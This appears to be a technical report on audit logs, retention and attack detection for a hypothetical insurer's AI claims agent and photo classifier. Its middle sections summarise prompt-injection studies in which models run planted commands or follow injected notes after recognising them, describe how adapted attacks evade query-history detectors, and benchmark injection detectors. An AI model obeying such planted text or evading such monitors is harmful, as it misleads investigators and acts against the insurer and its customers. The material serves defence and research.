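Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed that the proof for a tree of N records requires log₂ N hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash. If the insurer makes one entry for each of its 20,000 daily claims, the tree needs 15 levels (2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹⁵ is 32,768), and the proof is 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. One entry per agent step would mean about 80,000 entries a day and a proof of 17 hashes.

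The tree also helps with privacy, because a claimant's lawyer can check the records of one claim against the root while seeing only hashes of other people's records.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A second kind of proof in their design shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. For a tree of 20,000 entries, this proof takes at most 16 hashes. They also warn that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. The insurer might give one root to the regulator and another to the claimant, and each tree would pass every check. Putting the root where both will see the same one protects against this.

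Bayer and colleagues proposed publishing roots in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The insurer now has more convenient options. *Mandato* recommends timestamps from a provider that meets the EU's "qualified" standard, because EU law then presumes that the stamped data are intact. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, published their roots on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. At that rate, the insurer would pay under two dollars a day. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral keeper. A qualified timestamp on an hourly root is probably the better choice for the insurer, since European courts already have rules for it.

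Someone still has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it without being discovered.

### What these methods cannot show

A valid chain shows that the records have not changed since the deposit, but it does not show that they were true when the system wrote them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an attacker controls the logging machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. If a compromised agent records an approval that handler-117 never gave, the chain will preserve the false approval just as it would a real one. The forged policy document in the sample record would also pass every check, because the log accurately records what the agent read.

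A chain also cannot reveal events that the system never recorded. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms, but it protects only the events that reach it. The insurer still needs its bank's list of payments to spot a payment that bypassed the log.

Timestamps have a similar weakness. Haber and Stornetta explain that a timestamp proves a document existed by a certain time, and so was not backdated. The document could still be much older. If the insurer's software held records for an hour before adding them to the chain, someone could alter them during that hour without leaving a trace.

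### Logged text can attack its readers

An input log is full of text from strangers, some of whom may be attackers. If the insurer stores a claimant's letter as a web page and an investigator opens it in a browser, any code in the page may run on the investigator's computer. The log viewer should therefore display everything as plain text.

Language models that read the log are harder to protect, because plain text is enough to attack them. An insurer with 80,000 new records a day will want a model to search and summarise them. A letter containing instructions that misled the claims agent in March may also mislead the model that investigates the case in July.

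*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured this risk for models that read the logs of cloud computing services and repair faults. The test had 42 log samples, of which 32 contained a planted instruction and ten were harmless. In April 2026, Shah gave them to eight models, five times each, and intercepted the models' commands so that none ran. When the models had permission to fix problems, the share of trials in which they tried to run the exact planted command ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

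Models sometimes issued dangerous commands even when they recognised an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 72 per cent of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19 per cent of trials it issued a different dangerous command. Llama's high rate partly reflects a general tendency to act, since it also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs.

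Telling the models to report findings and not carry out fixes brought the rate to zero for four models and below two per cent for three more, but Llama still followed the instructions in 30 per cent of trials. Shah also tried four security filters. One did not inspect this kind of text, and the others each caught at most one of the 32 attacks, though they detected the same instructions when Shah presented them without the surrounding log entries. Shah wrote all the samples by hand, let the models run commands unusually freely, and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the individual rates matter less than the spread between them.

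A model with no power to act can still mislead an investigator. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini classify security logs, summarise them and recommend a response. Across all three tasks, planted text succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time without defences and 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence they tried. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. One type of planted text corrupted 96 per cent of summaries without defences and 38 per cent with the strongest defence. The corrupted summaries rarely called an attack harmless outright. More often they left it out or played it down, so a program that searched the summaries for false all-clears would have missed nearly all of them.

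Human review is only a partial safeguard because the model also reads text that is hidden from the reviewer, as Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. They planted notes on disk images and had a small model investigate them. One note led the model to report that photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratops. The model could not see the photographs and had no other information about them. In another run, the model considered whether a note was an attack, then followed its instructions anyway. These were single demonstrations, and the notes misled larger models less often.

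Several rules for the insurer follow from these experiments:

- The model that analyses logs should be able to read records and nothing else. It needs no access to payments, email or the internet.
- A person should approve any action it proposes, and a fixed program should block the most dangerous ones outright. Shah recommends both, because they work even if nobody notices the injection.
- The prompt should mark logged text as untrusted data. This is cheap and helps somewhat, but Pandey and Bhujang found it insufficient on its own.
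- The model should cite the exact field behind any finding that a claim is harmless, and the investigator should open that field in the form the model received, hidden text included.

Breitinger and colleagues advise treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify. An investigator who quotes the model's summary in a report without reading the records may be repeating the attacker's version of events.

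### When the log itself is the harm

On 29 January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret access keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found it could run commands on it, so an intruder could have altered the entries as well as read them. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem. It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data first.

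DeepSeek stored its users' conversations in one place and left it unsecured, so the conversations were exposed without any attack on the model. The insurer's log would be at least as sensitive. Six months of letters would cover more than 3.6 million claims and include addresses, bank details, descriptions of injuries and accounts of who was at home when a pipe burst. A thief could impersonate customers using the same fields that help an investigator reconstruct a decision.

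### What data-protection law asks

Investigators would like to keep every input in full for years, since they cannot know in advance which ones will matter. However, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes, must limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes, and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as necessary. It must also secure the data and be able to demonstrate that it follows these rules.

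These rules still allow input logs. The GDPR expressly recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It sets no general retention period, so the insurer has to choose one and justify it. "A poisoned photograph can take ten months to come to light" is a much better justification than "we might need it some day", because a regulator can check the reasoning.

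The purpose also limits what the insurer may do with the log later. If it collects letters to investigate attacks, it cannot simply reuse them to rank its handlers by speed or to train a new model. It needs an additional legal ground to process health details in the letters. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in some cases, demand its deletion, but the insurer can keep data that it needs for a legal claim or that another law requires it to keep.

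### Redaction and what it destroys

Redacting personal details before storage reduces the harm of a leak, but it can also remove evidence. If software blanks out every account number, an investigator can no longer tell whether the number in a payment came from the claimant's letter or from an injected line. The redacted letter will not match the hash of the original, and a replay may produce a different result because the model would receive different text. Automatic redaction could also delete part of an injected instruction that resembles a name or an address.

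Replacing each detail with a consistent code preserves more information. If every appearance of one account number becomes "account-7731", the investigator can still see that forty claims were paid into the same account. The insurer should compute these codes with a secret key rather than an ordinary hash, because a ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values and a single graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find the match. Coded data still count as personal data under the GDPR as long as somebody can reverse the coding.

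The insurer could sensibly give analysts a coded copy for daily work and keep the original text, encrypted, for a shorter time for the few cases that need it. This is a form of tiered retention, in which the most revealing material is deleted soonest.

### Deleting records without breaking the chain

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks every later link. To allow deletion, systems usually chain the hashes of the records and keep the contents elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents and, when a person asks for deletion, clears them but leaves the row in the log. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a record existed.

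Whether destroying a key erases a record depends partly on how the system makes its encryption keys. If each record has its own random key, destroying that key makes every copy of the record unreadable, including copies on backup tapes. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive all the keys from one master secret, so anyone who holds the master secret can recreate a destroyed key. With that design, the insurer has to find and delete every copy of the encrypted text, including those in backups.

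The hash remains after the contents are deleted, and an attacker could still use the guessing attack described above to recover a short field such as an account number, though not a 60 KB context. The software can prevent this by adding a random value to the field before hashing and deleting that value along with the contents. Schneier and Kelsey's design avoids the problem by hashing the encrypted text instead.

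Crosby and Wallach offer a more thorough method for routine deletion. Their tree can include labels, such as an expiry date for each record. The operator can then delete expired records and prove that it deleted nothing else, so an auditor can distinguish scheduled deletion from a cover-up.

### Who may open the log, and who else has a copy

Access rules limit the harm from keeping a log for a long time. The staff who run the claims agent should not be able to change its log, and claims handlers rarely need to read it. The insurer could require a case number and a second person's approval to open full letters and photographs, and record each opening in a separate chain. Encryption can enforce some of these limits. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives keys for only those three. The restriction fails if a court or a thief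 obtains the key for the whole batch.

The insurer's log may not be the only copy. Companies that sell access to language models commonly keep customers' inputs and outputs for a limited time, often about 30 days, to look for misuse. Some offer approved business customers a zero-retention contract, under which the vendor stores neither after returning the answer. This removes a copy that the insurer cannot guard, but the vendor will then be unable to help if the insurer's own logging fails, or to search old requests for signs of an attack. Before signing such a contract, the insurer should make sure that its own log is complete. It should also check what the contract leaves out, since files and conversation histories stored with the vendor may fall under different terms.

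### When a court overrides the schedule

A court can override a retention schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other news organisations, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI appealed and called the order an "overreach". The order meant that OpenAI kept conversations that users had chosen to delete, even though those users were not parties to the lawsuit.

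The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025 but required it to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and a continuing duty to preserve the output of certain accounts the two sides had agreed on. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

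OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, since there was nothing to preserve. The insurer should not delete evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it can prepare for one by labeling every record with a claim number. It can then suspend deletion for the disputed claims and let the other records expire on time. Without such labels, it may have to keep everything to comply.

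### A retention schedule for the insurer

There is little public data on how long attacks on AI systems stay hidden, so the hypothetical schedule below is based on the insurer's own timetable. It assumes that audits catch a bad payment within four months and that customers have three years to sue. If a statute requires the insurer to keep logs longer, the insurer must do so.

| What the insurer keeps | How long | How late an attack may surface |
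|---|---|---|
| Full text context of every claim | 6 months | An injected letter does its damage the same day. An audit may take four months to find it, and two more allow time to open a case. |
| Photographs as the classifier saw them, with hashes, embeddings and grades | 12 months | A poisoned photograph may do harm six months after it arrives, and an audit may take four months more. |
| Original photographs from flagged claims and the random one per cent | 12 months | The same delay applies, and these show detail that the smaller images lack. |
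| Each note in the agent's memory, with the letter behind it | Until the note is deleted, plus 6 months | A false note can mislead the agent for as long as it remains in memory. |
| Every version of each policy document, with its upload history | 3 years after withdrawal | A forged document can affect claims until somebody withdraws it, and customers may dispute those claims for three years. |
| Records without the full text, with personal details in coded form | 3 years | A customer may sue at the end of the three years. |
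| Roots of the Merkle trees | Indefinitely | They contain no readable customer data and, at one an hour, take up about 280 KB a year. |
| Everything about a claim under investigation or in dispute | Until the case closes | The investigation may uncover related attacks. |

The twelve-month retention period for photographs is based on the retraining cycle. A dishonest garage might submit a photograph the day after the insurer retrains its classifier. The photograph would not be used in training until three months later, and the classifier trained on it would then run for another three. If that classifier gives a wrong grade on its last day of use, an auditor may not see it for four more months, ten months after the garage submitted the photograph. The remaining two months give the investigator time to act.

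This calculation works only if each new classifier learns from the latest quarter's photographs alone. If the insurer trains on every photograph it has collected, a poisoned one can influence every later version, and no fixed retention period is long enough. The insurer would then have to keep each training photograph for as long as any classifier that learned from it is in use, plus the time an audit takes. Training only on recent photographs would therefore improve both privacy and security, although it might make the classifier less accurate on rare kinds of damage.

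A detector's flag should not be a reason to keep a claim beyond these periods. Nearly all flagged claims are honest, so keeping them indefinitely would mostly mean storing data on innocent customers. Once a handler clears a claim, its data should expire on the same schedule as other claims' data.

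## Detecting attacks on classifiers from their query history

The insurer's classifier grades each photograph separately, but signs of an attack often appear only when somebody compares several photographs. Stateful detection means judging a query by comparing it with earlier ones. The input log can supply the necessary record of those earlier queries.

### Why attackers send near-identical queries

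Someone with a copy of the classifier could calculate which pixels to change, but an outsider has to find them by trial and error. To get a scratched door graded as severe damage, a fraudster would alter the photograph slightly, submit it and see whether the grade changes. The fraudster learns little from one answer, so has to submit many slightly different versions to find a helpful change, then repeat the process from the altered photograph.

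Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give two reasons why an attacker's queries resemble each other. First, each round of the attack changes the picture only slightly, and an attacker who sees only the classifier's answer has to test many points close to the current picture. Second, the finished picture must still look like the original, so the queries cannot move far from it. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

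*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested six published attacks against an undefended ImageNet classifier. The fastest needed 346 queries on average and the slowest 15,425. In the insurer's input log, such an attack would appear as hundreds of versions of the same door image.

The insurer partly controls how easy these trials are. If claimants see a grade only after filing a claim, and each claim includes three photographs, an attacker would have to file 116 claims to make 346 queries. An app that offers free instant estimates would remove that obstacle.

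### Checking one photograph

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the parts that these detectors have in common:

- The feature extractor turns each query into a compact description.
- The query store holds the descriptions of earlier queries.
- The similarity measure calculates how close two descriptions are.
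- The threshold sets how close they must be for the detector to act.

Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, shows how these fit together. With its ImageNet settings, it would check one of the insurer's shrunken photographs as follows:

1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The software sorts them into bins 50 wide, so a change from 120 to 123 disappears.
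2. It lays the numbers out in one long row and takes every run of 50 consecutive numbers, which gives 150,479 overlapping runs.
3. It hashes each run together with a secret value, so that an outsider cannot compute the same hashes.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. This works like a random sample, except that the same picture always gives the same 50.
5. It looks for those hashes in the store. If more than 25 of them match one earlier picture, it flags the query. It also adds the new fingerprint to the store.

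Suppose the fraudster's first photograph of the door matches nothing, so the classifier grades it. The second version, with a few pixels changed, shares 44 of its 50 hashes with the first, so the detector flags it. A different claimant's photograph of a similar door might share only one or two hashes with it, so it would pass.

In tests on small images, lowering Blacklight's threshold from 25 to 15 helped it catch more of the attacks that made large, visible changes. Detection of one type of attack rose from 75 to 100 per cent, but the false positive rate also rose, from about zero to 0.74 per cent.

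### From banned accounts to a shared store

Chen and colleagues built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It kept a separate history for each account, reduced every picture to an embedding of 256 numbers, and calculated the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in that account's history. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of the ordinary training pictures. When the detector flagged a query, the operator would close the account.

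Researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. Two unmodified attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one set off the detector 288 times on average and the other 6,377 times. An attacker would need a new account after each detection. When the researchers disguised an attack's queries, the best version still set off the detector 97 times.

Attackers can evade this approach by switching accounts, which are often cheap. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any it flags. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it with five attacks on four classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although one slow-moving type took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same researchers' comparison on CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the attack queries,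 partly because it cleared its history after each detection. Attackers who continued under new accounts succeeded against it 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

Hooda and colleagues then asked how well any such detector could do. In their simplest model, the detector flags a query only if its features exactly match those of an earlier one. The share of attack queries it can catch, d, then has an upper limit:

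d ≤ 1 − e(1 − f)

Here f is the false positive rate, and e is the probability that the attacker's alteration changes the features of a typical picture. If e is 30 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent, the detector can catch at most about 70 per cent of the queries. Increasing f to 10 per cent raises the limit only to 73 per cent. In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries matters much more than the false positive rate the defender will accept.

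Hooda and colleagues extended the proof to detectors with an adjustable threshold, and tested Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA on up to a million images. Thresholds that caught more attack queries also produced more false alarms. The attacker faced a trade-off too, because widely spread queries were harder to detect but gave poorer guidance on how to change the image.

In the same year, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that at least one adapted attack succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time against each of four such detectors, including the 2019 design and Blacklight. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models, where attackers who repeatedly try to get around a model's restrictions can exploit the way clustering-based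 defences group queries.

### Why CCTV frames set off the older detectors

The older detectors also wrongly flagged queries from honest users. A fixed CCTV camera keeps filming the same street and parked cars, so a detector that looks only for a close match among stored queries will find one for nearly every frame. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the rate of false alarms by treating each frame of 100 randomly chosen videos of faces as a query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68 per cent of the frames and PIHA 23.66 per cent.

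The insurer would face the same problem on a smaller scale. A claimant may photograph a dent five times without moving, or the claims app may resend a picture after losing its connection. A garage may photograph every car it repairs against the same wall.

Li, Zhang and colleagues addressed this by judging the whole series of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so related queries form a network. It adds up the similarities in each network to find unusually large, dense ones, and a small neural network then checks their shape. Attack queries usually form one large network, while video frames form several scattered ones. This method cut the false positive rate on the video frames to 0.23 per cent. The adapted attacks from 2023 had an average success rate of 4.08 per cent against it, compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent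 against PIHA. It detected attacks after about 20 queries, later than Blacklight but still early in most attacks.

### Testing the scores for a trend

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the scores that a classifier usually computes for every possible answer, such as 0.91 for "light damage" and 0.06 for "severe damage". The earlier detectors ignored these scores. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the scores should vary without a pattern across a series of CCTV frames but show a trend during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers.

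Their method begins with a similarity search much like Blacklight's, but with more randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what will match. The search has a deliberately low threshold, so it collects many harmless series as well. Once a series contains at least 15 similar queries, the detector takes the answer that the classifier gave for the first picture and lists that answer's score for every picture in order. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

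Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k)

In this formula, n is the number of pictures and r_k is the correlation between scores k places apart. The sum runs from k = 1 to a chosen maximum. A large Q means the order of the scores is unlikely to be random.

In a hypothetical series of 15 versions of the scratched door, the score for "light damage" falls by the same amount each time, and the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8. Q, calculated from that correlation alone, is 11.7, and a random series would produce a value this high less than one time in a thousand. In 15 honest photographs of one dent, the correlation might be 0.1. Q would be 0.18, which a random series would exceed about two times in three. Lee and colleagues flag a series if this probability is below 0.025.

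They compared their method with Blacklight on 100 series of each kind, with 50 pictures per series. The table shows how many series each detector flagged when the pictures came from ImageNet or, for the CCTV series, from camera footage.

| Kind of series | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
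| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| CCTV stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight to avoid false alarms made it miss more than half of the attacks. The new method caught every attack and raised no false alarms in 300 harmless query series, although its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one per cent.

A harder test mixed attack queries from five types of attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The true positive rate was 1.00 in every case but one, where it was 0.98. The false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.06 on ImageNet, with a maximum of 0.09. Blacklight's false positive rate on ImageNet averaged 0.42. Lee and colleagues attribute the new method's false alarms to images with overlapping backgrounds, so an insurer whose garages photograph cars against the same wall might see more of them. The new method took an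 average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues also tested two of the adapted attacks from 2023 against the similarity search alone, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attacks were probably weaker than the adapted versions of the same two attacks that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, those versions beat Blacklight 82 and 98 per cent of the time, whereas the ones in the 2026 test never did. Lee and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat both the similarity search and the correlation test.

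The assumption about honest pictures may also fail in some settings. For example, the scores for a CCTV camera's frames could drift steadily as night falls, without any attack. This matters less for the insurer, because claimants rarely send 15 pictures of one dent.

To use this method, the insurer has to log the classifier's score for each possible grade, not just the final grade. The method takes little computing time. Lee and colleagues processed about 30,000 ImageNet-sized queries in 2.5 minutes on an ordinary server, so a day's photographs would take about five minutes.

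### How many alerts are real

In the earlier example of 20,000 claims, only about one flagged claim in fifty was an attack. The same arithmetic for single photographs shows how much a lower false positive rate helps. Suppose that 30 of the insurer's 60,000 photographs on one day are manipulated, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of photographs that are manipulated, then

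share of alerts that are real = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

Here b is 0.0005. The table shows the result for four false positive rates and assumes that checking an alert takes three minutes.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27 | about 3,600 | 0.7% | 181 hours |
| 1% | 27 | about 600 | 4% | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | 27 | about 60 | 31% | 4 hours |
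| 0.04% | 27 | about 24 | 53% | 2.5 hours |

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the insurer would need about four people to check the alerts, and 22 of every 23 alerts would be false. Reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent would help far more than catching the last three manipulated photographs. The 6 per cent rate from Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests would be unworkable for single photographs, though their test stream contained an unusually large share of near-identical pictures.

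Published tests often include a far higher share of attacks than a real system would see. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), a study of detectors and attackers that adapt to each other, assumes in most of its tests that half of all queries are attacks, though it notes that the true share depends on the setting. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic 1 per cent. On average, 98 per cent of their detector's alerts were real attacks, with a true positive rate of 96 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent. Attacks on the insurer are 20 times rarer, so only about 55 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be real attacks there.

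### What to do with an alert

The insurer should group alerts before anyone reads them. If one fraudster sent all 30 manipulated photographs, the 27 true alerts form a single case. False alerts are more likely to be single photographs or small groups from unrelated customers. Sorting the cases by the number of similar photographs should put the real attack near the top, even with 600 false alerts that day.

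Li, Shan and colleagues considered three responses to a flagged query. Closing the account punishes honest customers for false alarms, and a determined attacker will open another. Returning a misleading answer takes more work, and an insurer could hardly give a customer a deliberately false grade. They preferred rejecting the query, which barely inconveniences an honest user and stops the attack if the detector catches nearly all of the attack's queries.

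The insurer can do better by accepting the photograph, withholding the automatic grade and asking an employee to assess the damage. An honest claimant waits a little longer, and the fraudster doesn't learn the classifier's answer. The insurer should send the claimant the same message it uses for routine manual checks, so that the message doesn't reveal the alert. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query revealed the attack.

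OWASP recommends matching the response to how confident the alert is. A weak alert may need only a log entry, while a stronger one could justify slowing an account's queries or monitoring it more closely. Each alert should include the time, the source, the suspected type of attack, its severity, and the query and answer that triggered it. The insurer should also record what the employee concluded. After a few weeks, it can use these records to calculate the false positive rate on its own photographs, which is more useful than a rate measured on ImageNet, and adjust the threshold.

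### How far back the detector should look

A detector can find a series of attack queries only if enough of them are in the query store at the same time. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries from someone limited to one a minute, which takes about seven days. A store covering one day would contain at most 1,440 of those queries. That is enough for any detector described here, but a patient attacker could leave fewer in the store by querying more slowly.

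If a detector flags an attack only after finding m similar queries in a store that covers W days, an attacker can evade it by sending no more than m − 1 queries every W days. An attack of n queries then takes about nW/(m − 1) days. With a one-day store, an attack of 1,000 queries takes 1,000 days if the detector needs two similar queries, but only 71 days if it needs 15. With a 30-day store, the 71 days become nearly six years. Detectors that wait for more similar queries raise fewer false alarms, but they need to store queries for longer.

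Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that if their detector, Blacklight, emptied its store of queries every day, the fastest attack that paused to avoid detection would take about three years. For their own detector, Chen and colleagues calculated that storing 100 hours of queries would make their best attack take more than a year. They also considered keeping a fixed number of queries, but this is less reliable when all customers share a store, because a busy day would push out older queries sooner.

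A defender does not know in advance which customer will attack or when. *AdvQDet* (2024), which describes another detector of this kind, points out that looking further back therefore means storing more queries from every customer. The insurer already plans to keep an embedding of every photograph for 12 months. It could check each new photograph against those from the past 30 days before releasing a grade, and search the full 12 months overnight. Blacklight's fingerprints would not suit the longer search if the insurer changed the secret value at every reset, as Li, Shan and colleagues suggest, because fingerprints made with different secret values do not match.

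### Attacks that leave no trail of queries

Query history cannot reveal an attack that a fraudster prepared on a substitute model trained on similar photographs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a simple attack of this kind made an unprotected classifier misread 74 per cent of the pictures. The one method they tried for forcing a particular wrong answer, which the insurer's fraudster would want, worked 19 per cent of the time. These tests favoured the attacker, because the substitute was trained on the same pictures as the classifier.

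Better training can help against attacks that the query log cannot detect. When Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on adversarial examples from several other models, the 74 per cent fell to 14 per cent and the 19 per cent fell to 1 per cent, but the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

A single crude attempt also leaves no series of similar queries to detect. The attackers in the phishing study described earlier cropped and blurred their images, and a claimant could do that once and get lucky. A fraudster who doesn't care which photograph the classifier gets wrong can submit several unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues note that someone looking for any error in a classifier with 92 per cent accuracy would expect to find one after about 13 pictures.

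Physical alterations are another gap. A claimant might put a sticker on the door or rub dirt into the scratch before taking the photograph, so the file is an unedited picture of an altered car. OWASP estimates that attacks using a small visible patch need only tens of queries, and a fraudster with a substitute model can run all of them without querying the insurer's model.

For these cases, the insurer needs checks that work on one photograph at a time, and OWASP describes several. Software can look for statistical features that are rare in normal pictures, or a second neural network can learn to recognise adversarial examples. The insurer can also grade the photograph and a slightly blurred copy. If the two grades differ greatly, the original grade may have depended on fine, artificial detail. This check is useful for investigations as well as screening, because the insurer could run it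 months later on stored originals.

None of these checks is reliable alone. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. Blurring does little against a large sticker, and ordinary camera noise makes small patches harder to find. The checks also produce false alarms, so the calculation for 60,000 photographs a day applies to them too.

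## Detecting hidden instructions in the inputs of language models

A fraudster usually has to send hundreds of near-identical photographs to fool the insurer's image classifier, and these stand out in the query history, but an injected instruction may need only one letter. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections, most of them from real websites, on seven language-model agents. On the first attempt, the injections succeeded in between 0.5 and 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent. If the insurer's agent were as vulnerable as the worst of these, five such letters a day would produce a successful attack about every five days, and the letters would not need to resemble one another.

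Injected text can also look ordinary. Legitimate letters often contain instructions, such as "please pay the garage directly", so a detector has to distinguish requests meant for the insurer from text meant to divert its agent.

The people named in the log may not have written the instruction. The handler usually does not know about it, and the claimant may have pasted in a garage's estimate without noticing that it contained a hidden line. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70 per cent of injections on the public web were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

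An operator can look for injections in five main ways, each of which needs different data:

| Method | What the log must contain | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a classifier on each passage | Each passage as the agent received it, and preferably the original | Attacks in a form unlike the classifier's training data |
| Compare actions with the request | The user's request, tool calls and tool results | False facts that contain no instruction |
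| Group similar text across senders | Text or embeddings from many accounts | A single, unique letter |
| Watch writes to memory | Each note, with its source and time | Harm within a single claim |
| Rescan stored inputs | Full text for as long as the search should reach back | Wording that nobody has yet reported |

### Classifiers that read each passage

Most injection detectors are small language models that give each passage a score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them, along with two general-purpose models used as judges, which were also given the user's request.

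Liu used two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, which produced text that was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. A third test, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For each test, Liu set the detectors' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

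The first three columns of figures show the true positive rate at that threshold. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would have stopped at its usual threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
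| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not reported |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA but missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the results containing those instructions and 56 per cent of the results containing the other nine, so having the 53 in its training data did not help. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks, but it did include documents and tool results with instructions planted in them. The insurer should therefore test detectors on its own letters and policy passages, with attacks planted in some of them.

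False alarm rates on harmless tool results were more consistent between the two workplaces, but the rates on ordinary prose did not predict them. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible. It flagged 29.5 per cent of harmless AgentDojo results but would have stopped twice that share of tasks, because a task usually involves several results. Likewise, if the insurer's agent reads ten passages per claim and the detector has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, nearly 10 per cent of honest claims, or about 1,900 a day, will contain a flagged passage.

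Liu's figures are probably optimistic, because the attacks were fixed and the thresholds came from the same harmless texts used in the tests.

### What one browser agent's log contained

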